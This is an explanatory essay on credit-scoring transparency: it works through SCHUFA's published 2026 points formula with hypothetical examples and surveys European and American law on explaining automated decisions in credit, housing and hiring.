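Before the change, people could look up a "base score", expressed as a percentage. SCHUFA calculated it from separate scores for different industries, with the bank score counting for 40%. SCHUFA never passed the base score on to companies, so the number people checked played no part in any decision about them.

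The industry scores that companies did receive drew on much more data. Leitz's *Mehr Transparenz für Verbraucher* cites Julia Gerhards, a lawyer at a regional consumer advice centre, for a figure of more than 250 features, while *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) gives about 100. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, another consumer advice centre, describes the method as logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the one that predicted traits from Facebook Likes. If that is correct, SCHUFA could have published those weights too.

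The new score launched on 17 March 2026 and runs from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks and says people and companies now see the same number. But only companies that have switched to the new score see that number. According to taz, about 25% of the companies that buy scores used the new one at launch. SCHUFA aimed to reach half by the end of 2026 and all of them by the end of 2028. Until then, someone can look up an excellent new score and still be refused because of an old one she can't recalculate.

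### Two scores, line by line

Two hypothetical women show how the formula works. One, a homeowner, has had a bank account for 25 years and a credit card for 18. She has lived in her house for 16 years, is still paying off the mortgage, and repaid a car loan long ago. One phone company has asked SCHUFA about her in the past year.

The newcomer arrived in Germany 14 months ago and opened a current account with an overdraft straight away. She moved into her flat eight months ago. In the past year she applied for a credit card without success, and three companies outside banking asked SCHUFA about her, months apart, when she signed up for services. Neither woman has a separate credit line or has ever missed a payment.

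| Criterion | Points | Homeowner | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None 264; just settled 100, after one year 135, after two 152; still open, no score | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | New 0; three months 3; one year 12; four years 23; ten 49; twenty 69; no contract 18 | 69 | 12 |
| Age of oldest credit card | New 0; six months 14; one year 23; five years 59; ten 74; fifteen 81; no card 24 | 81 | 24 |
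| Time at current address | New 0; seven months 6; ten years 63; fifteen 75; twenty 94 | 75 | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | None, or at least two years old, 36; newer, fewer | 36 | 36 |
| Account and card inquiries or contracts, past year | None 117; one 82; two 44; three or more 0 | 117 | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | None or one 99; two 71; three 40; four or more 0 | 99 | 40 |
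| New instalment loans, past year | None 66; one 48; two 32; three or more 0 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining loan term | No loan or a short term 61; six years or more 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Instalment loan record | Repaid 19; never had one 9; open or badly settled 0 | 19 | 9 |
| Mortgage | Yes 55; no 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Identity check on record | Yes 38; no 0 | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **Maximum 999** | **980** | **638** |

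SCHUFA explains most of these criteria on separate web pages. The points for credit lines, new loans and remaining terms come from taz and mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. The maximum points for all the criteria add up to 999, and someone with a default they had just settled and no other points would score 100, so the list seems complete.

The two women's scores differ by 342 points. The three criteria that measure length of history account for 183 of those points and the mortgage for 55, together 70% of the gap. Inquiries account for another 94 points and the repaid car loan for 10. Payment behaviour accounts for none, since both women have the full 264 points. If nobody had made an inquiry about the newcomer in the past year, she would have scored 732, and history and the mortgage would have accounted for 96% of the remaining gap.

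Suppose the homeowner had left a phone bill unpaid until it became a default, then paid it last week. SCHUFA records a default if, among other things, an undisputed bill is still unpaid after at least two written reminders. She would lose 164 points and score 816, still 178 more than the newcomer who has always paid on time. Her real score might be lower, because SCHUFA says an inquiry from a debt collector also counts against a person for 12 months. Its explanation of this criterion doesn't state how many points such an inquiry deducts.

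Scores fall into named classes, and press reports differ slightly on where the top one begins. mobiFlip lists "excellent" from 776, "good" from 709, "acceptable" from 642 and "sufficient" below that. Expatica, a website for people living abroad, also starts "excellent" at 776, but dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026) starts it at 779. The difference affects only people who score 776, 777 or 778. The homeowner is "excellent" under either threshold, even with the settled default.

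The newcomer, at 638, is in the lowest class that gets a score, and few people are in that class. mobiFlip reports that about 62% of people are rated excellent, 20% good and 8% acceptable, while another 8% have no score because of an open default. That leaves about 2% for the lowest class if the first three percentages are shares of everyone, or about 10% if they are shares only of people with a score.

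### What people can now work out

The newcomer needs four more points to become "acceptable". She will gain 31 points and reach 669 once the oldest of the three non-bank inquiries is more than a year old, provided nobody else inquires about her. She can put off a new phone contract until then. Mary Louis, who fell 119 points short of her landlord's threshold, could not plan this way.

Under the formula, she would have scored 679 in her first week in Germany, with a new account, a reported identity check and no other inquiries. Settling in has since lowered her score by 41 points. SCHUFA warns companies that it has little information about a person if it has known them for more than six months but they have no bank contract. Once they have one, it always supplies a score without that warning, however recently they arrived.

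People can also calculate which errors are worth correcting. Someone who has lived in the same flat for ten years loses 63 points if SCHUFA wrongly records that he has just moved in, which is almost the width of the "good" class. Some apparent errors follow from the scoring rules. SCHUFA waits 30 days after each anniversary at an address before adding points, so a person who checks on the anniversary will see no change.

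Other calculations show how a decision would change a person's score. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card and none for a card in its first six months. Someone with no recent inquiries who gets her first card therefore loses 59 points at once, 24 because she now has a card and 35 because she applied for it. A year later the application no longer counts, but the card is worth 23 points, one fewer than she got for having no card. After five years the card is worth 59 points.

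Publishing the score also lets people test SCHUFA's own advice to take out one large loan rather than several small ones. For someone who has never had an instalment loan, one short-term loan initially lowers the score by 27 points and two lower it by 43, so the advice is right if the terms are equally short. But a large loan may take longer to repay, and one with six years to run lowers the score by 88 points, about twice as much as the two short ones.

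Before the launch, Gerhards had complained that buying on invoice, which consumer centres recommend as the safest way to shop online, lowered the old score. She couldn't tell from the list of twelve criteria whether it would also lower the new one. The published points show that it can. SCHUFA deducts nothing for the first inquiry from a shop or phone company in a year, 28 points for the second and all 99 by the fourth, counting several inquiries within 28 days as one. But each shop decides whether to ask SCHUFA about a customer, so she can't be sure beforehand how many points a purchase will take off her score.

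Outsiders can also check some of SCHUFA's claims about the formula. The company says it has halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. The two inquiry criteria are together worth at most 216 of 999 points, or 22%, so the 20% figure looks right. Outsiders can't check the 40% figure this way because SCHUFA never published the old formula.

### Should a mortgage count?

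Publication has also made it easier to argue about what belongs in the score. In a commentary, mobiFlip objects that people with mortgages get 55 points while tenants get none, and that the score reflects a person's biography rather than whether she pays reliably today. SCHUFA replies that people with mortgages default less often, because banks check them thoroughly and usually lend only to people whose finances are stable. A mortgage is therefore a proxy for stability, but it seems an odd one, since a homeowner who pays it off would apparently lose the 55 points even though she owes less.

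Deleting age from a credit score leaves much of its effect in place, as with the netball players. SCHUFA lists date of birth among the data that its older scores could use, and Biallo (2026), a consumer finance publisher, reports that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria in the new one. But the new score still rewards people who have had a bank account with an overdraft for many years, and a 22-year-old cannot have had one for 20. Suppose a 22-year-old opened his account at 18, has no card, mortgage or past loans, and moved eight months ago. With a perfect payment record and no inquiries, he scores 743, which is "good" but not "excellent".

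SCHUFA defends its use of house moves on statistical grounds, and it may well be right that people who have just moved default more often on average. Critics could accept this and still say that a lender should not hold a move against someone. Before March 2026, the critics had to argue about this without knowing how much a move counted.

### Complaints about a published formula

People still found the score baffling after SCHUFA published the points. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that the federation's advice centres recorded between March and May. One person asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" People also complained that their rating had fallen although nothing in their lives had changed, that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general remarks, and that the score penalised sensible behaviour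 such as switching to a cheaper bank.

The advice centres chose especially striking cases, and vzbv warns that these cases can't show how common such problems are. But the points table can help explain individual complaints. One man reported a score of 695, rated only "acceptable", despite having more than €300,000 available and no debts. None of the twelve criteria measures savings, so his money could not have raised the score.

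People can't tell from the points table why their rating fell in March, because they would also need the old formula. SCHUFA says the two scores can't be compared. That is reasonable as a statement about the numbers, but a person who dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" still doesn't have the explanation she asked for.

Other complaints concern correcting the data. Knowing exactly how many points an error takes off a score is of limited use to someone who can't get the error corrected. One man reported that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he supplied an official certificate, which he would have to pay for. He also couldn't find out where the wrong date had come from.

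People who switch banks face a similar problem. vzbv suggests that data protection rules may prevent SCHUFA from counting a closed account indefinitely. If the closed account was someone's only bank contract and was over 20 years old, switching could lower their score by up to 104 points, 69 for the lost history and 35 for the new account. SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

In a survey by Verivox, a commercial site that compares financial products, 55.6% of Germans said they had never looked up their credit score. Fiedler (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Score* that only about one in ten had a mostly correct idea of how SCHUFA assesses people. Typical mistakes were to think that a high income or savings would improve a score.

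Verivox carried out the survey at the beginning of 2026, before the new score existed, so it shows how little people understood when the formula was secret. It can't establish Fiedler's conclusion that transparency is useless if nobody uses it. Asking the same questions again would show whether publication has helped, though someone else might be better placed to ask them because Verivox has a commercial interest in the subject.

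### What the points don't tell anyone

A person who knows her exact score still doesn't know whether it is good enough. SCHUFA says that each company sets its own conditions and often adds its own data, such as income and occupation, and that more and more companies use their own scoring systems. The newcomer can calculate that she has 638 points, but she can't work out whether a phone company requires 600 or 700, and SCHUFA can't tell her.

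She also can't tell how risky a score of 638 is. The old percentage was at least presented as a probability of payment. The new points don't by themselves indicate a probability, and SCHUFA's description of the score doesn't give the share of people at each level who default. She would see the same 638 points whether 3% or 30% of people with that score defaulted. At 3%, a lender that refused them all would turn away 97 good payers for every three bad ones. At 30%, refusing them would be much easier to defend.

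The reasons for the weights are missing too. SCHUFA writes that statistics show a higher risk among people who have recently moved, but it doesn't publish those statistics. A critic can see that 20 years at one address is worth 94 points but can't check whether it should be worth 50 instead.

The same gap makes it impossible to tell whether the simpler score predicts less well than the old ones. SCHUFA has not published the figures needed to compare them, and there seems to be no public comparison. Going from a hundred or more features to twelve would not necessarily reduce accuracy much, since many of the old features may have overlapped, like the employee's days off and missed training courses.

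SCHUFA appears to have the data for such a test. In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that SCHUFA keeps a second collection of "historical" payment data on millions of people. According to Abendzeitung's *Für Kreditentscheidungen*, SCHUFA confirmed this and said it needs the data to check new methods of calculating risk. Claudio Zeitz-Brandmeyer of vzbv doubts that companies would use such data only for tests. A credit bureau can also learn more than a single lender about refused applicants, because someone turned down by one bank may borrow from another that reports to the same bureau.

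SCHUFA said that the comparison tests take place only at BaFin, the German financial regulator. BaFin explained in *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) that it neither supervises credit bureaus nor monitors their calculation systems, so the tests don't mean that it vouches for the score.

### The scores outside the app

In September 2026 NDR and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA had another score besides the new one. Internal documents showed that it had offered lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025, according to the summary of their findings in dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bericht* (2026). SCHUFA calculates this score differently, does not show it to consumers in its app, and had not published its criteria or weights. Some large customers can also buy information about people, drawn from a pool of 40 criteria according to Hesse.

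SCHUFA replied that it had never promised a single score. It said it had always aimed to reduce about 50 scores to a few, with the new one making up a good 80% by 2028. There would probably also be a mortgage score and others for purposes such as debt collection. SCHUFA's reply may be literally true, but it is easy to see how people got the wrong impression. The launch press release began with the words "ein Score" (one score), according to Hampel and Heck in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*.

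SCHUFA also pointed out that it sends out the mortgage score only about 300 times a week, compared with 300,000 times for the new score. But it answers 350,000 inquiries on an average day, so the new score accompanies only about 12% to 17% of its answers, depending on whether that average covers weekends. The other answers don't necessarily include an old score, since some inquiries may not ask for a score at all. Still, six months after the launch, the published formula apparently played no part in most of SCHUFA's answers.

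The mortgage score is also weak evidence against the claim that twelve criteria are enough. Lenders may want it because the simple score leaves out something useful, or because a loan that runs for decades requires a different prediction. SCHUFA said it could not explain how customers use the additional data because it does not know. It promised to show the mortgage score in its app, with all the criteria, once that score becomes relevant to consumers in the home loan market, although lenders were already requesting it 300 times a week.

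## What does the law entitle people to know?

SCHUFA chose to publish the formula for its new score but not the one for its mortgage score. People who want information that a company hasn't volunteered need a legal right to it. In the European Union, that right usually comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The United States has separate laws for credit, background reports and, in a few places, hiring. Several of these rights apply only to certain kinds of decisions, and applicants often can't tell whether the decision about them qualifies.

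### A copy of the data

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy. They don't have to give a reason or show that they have been refused anything. Britain kept this right after leaving the EU, and the Uber drivers used it to get their trip records.

The right extends to conclusions a company has reached by itself. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, indicated that a woman could use the right to see the credit profile an agency had created about her.

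Someone who receives an incomplete copy of their data may not realise that anything is missing. The Berlin lawyer Beata Hubrig points out in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) that SCHUFA did not tell people who asked for their data about its second collection of old payment records. In October 2026, after formal legal warnings and heavy pressure, SCHUFA announced that it would give people access to those records.

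A copy of a person's data also doesn't explain their score. According to Blasek (2025), people who asked SCHUFA received a base score, such as 99.62%, and a rough account of the method, for instance that it was logistic regression. They did not learn which details about them had affected the score, or by how much.

### Scores that count as decisions

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and about the consequences for her. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree. Article 22 gives her a general right not to be subject to such decisions, but a company may still make one if a contract requires it, a law permits it or she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her have a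 human intervene, give her view and contest the result.

A credit bureau could once reply that it only calculated scores, while the bank that made the decision didn't know how the bureau had calculated them. The Court of Justice addressed this on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which arose after a woman failed to get a loan because of her SCHUFA score, according to the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024). The court ruled that a bureau makes an automated decision itself when it generates a score that is decisive for another party's decision, such as whether to grant a loan, according to a summary by another law firm, Heuking (2026). Otherwise, the court reasoned, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank usually couldn't give one. The landlords who used SafeRent were in much the same position as the bank.

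The ruling makes the bureau's duties depend on what another company does with the score. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One rejects everybody below 600, while the other has a loan officer who weighs the score among many other factors. SCHUFA has made a decision in the first case but perhaps not in the second, although it did the same work for both. The consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband objects in its position paper *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) that people can't see how either bank uses the score, so they can't know which rules the bureau had to follow or what information it owes them.

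### The procedure actually applied

In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, an Austrian phone company refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a mobile contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

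It had told her very little. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract.

In 2019 an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour, and the ruling became final. Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing further, but the Vienna city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and the court hearing her challenge appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Someone could use those scores to check whether the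 formula CK received was the one the company had used.

The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held in February 2025 that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not follow either. The agency can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated. It also has to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable score it showed her.

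The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. For example, SCHUFA could tell the newcomer with 638 points that she would have scored 669 with one fewer inquiry from outside banking.

That sentence is far easier to use than a formula with 250 inputs, but harder to check. A company could give CK a clear and plausible account of a procedure it never applied, and she could not find out. The Austrian judges had worried about this when they asked whether the law let her verify what she was told. The Court of Justice answered that the explanation must describe what actually happened, but CK still has no way to check whether the agency has complied.

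The ruling on trade secrets helps somewhat with this. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a company's business secrets, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, so a judge could examine a list of scores like the one the expert wanted without showing it to CK.

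### Proving that the score mattered

In 2023 four people in Germany asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores. It sent them tables of scores, rating levels and estimated probabilities that they would pay, and referred them to its website for more. In 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden largely sided with them and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the most important criteria.

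Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned those judgments on 21 October 2026 (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). The Dresden court had not established whether any company had based a decision about these people mainly on their scores. Without such a decision, neither Article 22 nor the right to an explanation applies. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) had similarly found that a claimant could not stop SCHUFA from scoring them unless they could point to a decision that rested on the score.

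This requirement looks nearly impossible for an applicant to meet. She knows that a bank refused her, but she would need the bank's files to learn whether the score or her salary was the reason. The plaintiffs suing Workday face a similar obstacle in proving that its software scored them.

The Federal Court therefore made the proof easier. According to the Berliner Zeitung (2026), a claimant needs to show only that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that an adverse decision about a contract followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, so she need not explain how it led to the decision.

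An applicant can prove both of these facts herself, since the free copy of her data lists the companies that received her scores and a refusal letter is dated. The presumption shifts the burden of providing the missing evidence to SCHUFA. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) explains that SCHUFA can rebut the presumption. To do so, it would probably need evidence from the bank, which it can request more easily than a rejected customer can because it is one of the bank's suppliers.

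The presumption will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 100 people are refused shortly after SCHUFA sends out their scores, and the score was decisive for 60 of them. If all 100 ask, SCHUFA may have to spend some time explaining scores to 40 people who were not strictly entitled to an explanation. If the court had insisted on proof from the bank's files, most of the 60 would probably have received none. The low standard is therefore easy to defend, and the judges said, as quoted in taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs*, that courts should not set the requirements too high.

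SCHUFA welcomed the judgments as confirming its practice on central points. But the Federal Court also found that the 2023 replies will have been inadequate if the claimants turn out to have had a right to an explanation. The cases are back in Dresden, where the four claimants can now try to show that they lost a contract.

Hubrig mainly objects that people must be refused before they can learn the rules. Someone who plans to look for a flat next year might want to know what is lowering her score while she can still do something about it. She could also lose points by getting the refusal that entitles her to ask, because under SCHUFA's new formula, a first application for a bank account or credit card takes 35 points off an otherwise clean record.

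### Weights and predictive power

On 20 November 2026 Germany replaced its old rule on scoring with § 37a of its data protection act. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a parliamentary committee report, contains the text and the official reasons for it. Anyone who produces a score covered by the section must tell the person on request:

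- which of her data and which criteria went into it
- how the most influential criteria, and categories of criteria, weigh against each other
- how much predictive power her particular score has
- which scores the company produced and who received them

The company must keep this information for a year, so that it can't defeat a request by deleting the records.

It is unclear who can use this right. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the right no longer depends on a refused loan or lease, while Hubrig expects it to apply at the same threshold as before. The wording supports Reuters' reading, since the provision requires an answer "on request" and mentions no refusal. But § 37a relies on a GDPR power that lets member states permit automated decisions under safeguards. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband notes that this power covers only scores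 that decisively influence a contract, so a court could limit the new right to those scores.

The dispute may matter less for SCHUFA than for other bureaus. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), citing Der Spiegel, says that SCHUFA is adding the data used, the most heavily weighted criteria and a measure of forecast quality to its free data copy. This applies to scores it calculates for companies from 20 November 2026. SCHUFA will also explain the older scores, whose formulas it never published.

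Predictive power is the item that people are least likely to understand. The committee suggests reporting a Gini coefficient, a measure of how well a score ranks people. Take one person who later paid and one who defaulted. If the score puts the payer higher in 80% of such pairs, the Gini coefficient is

2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

The coefficient is 0 for a score that ranks people at random and 1 for a perfect one. It describes the whole model, whereas § 37a concerns the predictive power of one person's score. With a coefficient of 0.6, the default rate among people with 638 points could be 3% or 30%. The committee also wants companies to compare the score with those of other parts of the population. This would show the newcomer that she ranks low, but not how often people like her fail to pay.

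The new section also bars some data from scores, including age, sex, name, payments into and out of bank accounts, material from social networks, and address data. The ban on address data could affect SCHUFA's published formula, which awards up to 94 points for how long someone has lived at their address. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) notes that the act doesn't expressly settle whether length of residence counts as address data. The committee gave the risk of discrimination as its reason for the ban. That reason applies more clearly to marking people down for living in a poor district than to marking them down for having moved, though the latter also hurts newcomers.

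A person can contest an automated decision based on such a score, give her own view and have a human decide. The committee estimated that this would happen 20,000 times a year. It assumed that there would be 8 million requests for information, that 5% would reveal something unfavourable, and that 5% of those people would object. It allowed 15 minutes for each challenge, including the time to gather the data and write a reply, at a cost of €8.50. These are guesses for a budget, but they suggest that nobody in parliament expected a thorough reinvestigation.

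The same act implements the EU's new consumer credit directive, and its credit rules also apply from 20 November 2026. According to its text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), a lender must tell a customer clearly if it has used automated processing of her data to personalise an offer. The lender need not say whether this made the offer better or worse, and New York's notice about personalised prices has the same gap. A lender that refuses a loan must inform her promptly, and an older provision, § 30 of the data protection act, requires it to add whether credit bureau information was the reason. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband wants every company that refuses a contract or worsens its terms because of a score to name the score, the bureau and the part the score played. That would have helped CK, who was dealing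 with a phone company rather than a lender.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American credit law requires a lender to explain a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. She doesn't need a presumption like the German one, because the lender knows the reason and has to disclose it.

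The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to give a reason as short as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted. The newcomer in Germany would learn from such a notice that her recent move had counted against her, but not how many points she had lost for it.

The lender also has some choice about which reasons to give. The commentary accepts more than one way of finding the principal reasons in a points system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this made-up example, the two methods produce different reasons.

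| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 17 | 20 |

Her biggest shortfall is 15 points for credit history when she is compared with people who barely passed, but 15 points for income when she is compared with everyone. The notice might therefore lead her to wait for her credit history to grow or to look for a better-paid job, depending on which comparison the lender used. The first comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to pass next time. With only three factors, a lender could list them all, but a model with hundreds of inputs gives the lender much more choice over which ones to report.

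Tenants and job applicants don't get these notices, because Regulation B covers only credit. They may be able to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. A landlord who turns down an applicant wholly or partly because of such a report must say so and name the company that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy. If she disputes an entry, the company usually has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify. An employer must show a job applicant the report before acting on it, which gives the applicant a chance to object first.

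"Wholly or partly" is much easier to meet than the European requirement that a score be decisive. But the American right mainly covers the facts in the report. The act expressly excludes risk scores and other predictors from the file that a company must show, although separate provisions let people obtain their credit scores and the main factors behind them. Someone in Mary Louis's position could use the right to remove an eviction that belonged to another person, but not to learn how much the remaining entries counted toward her score.

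The Eightfold suit will test whether a score for job applicants falls under this act. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that the act can cover scores that outside companies supply to employers. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, after the change of president. The statute did not change, so the court can still conclude that it covers such scores.

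California has gone further with regulations under its general privacy law. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, which cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses automated technology for these decisions and, on request, explain the technology's logic and how the business used its output to decide about them. The business may leave out trade secrets. Unlike Dun & Bradstreet, a Californian company doesn't first have to submit the alleged secret to a court or regulator, so the person may have to start a dispute to find out whether the secrecy claim is justified.

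### When a person signs the decision

An employer could avoid some of these duties by having a recruiter approve whatever the software recommends. Lawmakers have tried several ways to prevent this.

| Law | What brings a decision under it | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | It rests solely on automated processing, or on a score that decides the matter | The procedure and principles applied |
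| California's privacy regulations | Software replaces human judgement, or substantially replaces it | The logic, and how the business used the output |
| EU consumer credit directive | Automated processing forms part of a credit check | An explanation and a human review |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Software takes the decision or supports it | An explanation, with written reasons for serious measures |
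| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An operator relies on the output of a high-risk system | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |

Under the first two laws, the result depends on what the recruiter did. European regulators have advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision. California requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently. These conditions are sensible, but the applicant can't observe any of them, since the rejection email is the same whether the recruiter spent four seconds or ten minutes on the file.

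This question mostly doesn't arise under the other three laws, because they also apply when software only contributes to a decision. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. A platform must tell them the main parameters of its automated decisions and the relative importance of each. It must also explain individual decisions, and give written reasons if it suspends an account or withholds pay. Uber's drivers in Britain can't use the directive, because Britain has left the EU.

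Article 86 of the AI Act applies more widely, including to hiring, credit and public benefits, but only if the decision has significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest in these areas. Such a delay would affect Article 86, because it covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk. The explanation may also contain little detail, since an employer could accurately describe a system's role by writing that it ranked the applicants and a recruiter considered the ranking.

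### Do employers comply?

New York City has the longest experience with a law made for hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools have had to tell candidates about them, commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary of it. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

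The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly, for instance as relying on a score with no other factors considered. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company ignored the law, used its software in a way the law doesn't cover, or had no such software. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

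Enforcement has not resolved this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. A system that relies on complaints is unlikely to do better, because candidates who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that a tool scored them.

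CK knew whom to complain to and won a final judgment, but she was still in court more than five years later over a contract for €10 a month. Few people would pursue a case that long over so little money, so the number of disputes is a poor measure of how many companies give proper explanations.

### Error rates and inferences

The audits in New York compare how often a tool selects different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the summary reports an "impact ratio" of 0.8 for women. A rejected candidate can learn from this that women were selected less often, but not how many of the rejected women would have been good at the job, which the employer usually doesn't know either.

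None of the rights described here entitles a person to know how often a system wrongly rejects people. The German rule on predictive power comes closest, but a Gini coefficient doesn't reveal that rate. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must inform operators about accuracy, but Article 86 doesn't require operators to pass the figures on. A person may therefore receive a good explanation of a decision and have no reason to trust the system less, even if it is wrong half the time.

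An inference can be hard to challenge even after it is disclosed. A European employee can ask for a copy of her data and discover that she has been labelled a "likely leaver". The GDPR lets her correct inaccurate data, but she can hardly prove in advance that a forecast is wrong. If a manager merely kept the label in mind when deciding promotions, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply, and the employee could not demand to know how the software produced it.

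Lawmakers sometimes forbid an inference instead. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using personal data to infer a worker's emotional state or predict whether he will join a union. Germany's ban on using age in credit scores is weaker because it covers only the inputs, so the length of a customer's credit history can still serve as a proxy for her age.

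## What would adequate transparency consist of?

European and American law covers which decisions a person can ask about more fully than what the answer should enable her to do. A refused applicant may want to correct an error, contest the decision or improve her chances next time. An operator has to find out whether the system is suited to its task, while an outside auditor examines it for misuse. Each needs different information, early enough to act on it.

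| Who needs it | Information | Form | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | Data and inferences about her, main factors, threshold, what would change the result, how to appeal | A one-page notice | With the decision, though she needs the threshold before she applies |
| Operator | The outcome the system predicts, its errors at each threshold, changes between versions | Tables and test cases from its own applicants | Before buying, and before every update |
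| Auditor | The rule, the training data, a log of decisions and outcomes | Direct access under a duty of confidentiality | Before launch, and later without warning |

Publishing the whole rule would not meet all these needs. SCHUFA's points table lets people calculate their scores exactly, but it doesn't include any lender's threshold or an error rate.

### Two ways to reverse one refusal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation of every automated decision, favourable or not. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their circumstances to get a different decision. An operator can find a counterfactual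 by altering an applicant's data and running the system again, so it doesn't have to publish or even understand the system's decision rule.

Suppose a lender uses the following formula, with income and card debt in thousands of pounds:

score = income + 2 × years in current job − 3 × card debt

It lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant earns £32,000, has spent two years in her job and owes £5,000 on her credit cards. Her score is 32 + 4 − 15 = 21, nine points short. Dividing the shortfall by the weight of an input gives the change that would be enough on its own:

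- income: 9 / 1, or £9,000 more a year
- card debt: 9 / 3, or £3,000 less

Both explanations are true, but they would lead her to do different things. If the lender mentions only income, she may look for a better-paid job. A new job would reset her years in the job to zero, so with £41,000 she would score 41 − 15 = 26 and the lender would refuse her again. She would need £45,000. If the lender mentions the debt, she might pay off £3,000 from her savings and reapply within weeks. A counterfactual is true only if everything else stays the same, and people who act on it often change something else.

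The choice of explanation also affects whether she discovers a mistake. Suppose she paid off £3,000 last month and the credit bureau has not recorded it yet. An explanation that mentions her debt would prompt her to check the figure, but one about her income would give her no reason to. Correcting the figure would be enough to bring her score up to 30.

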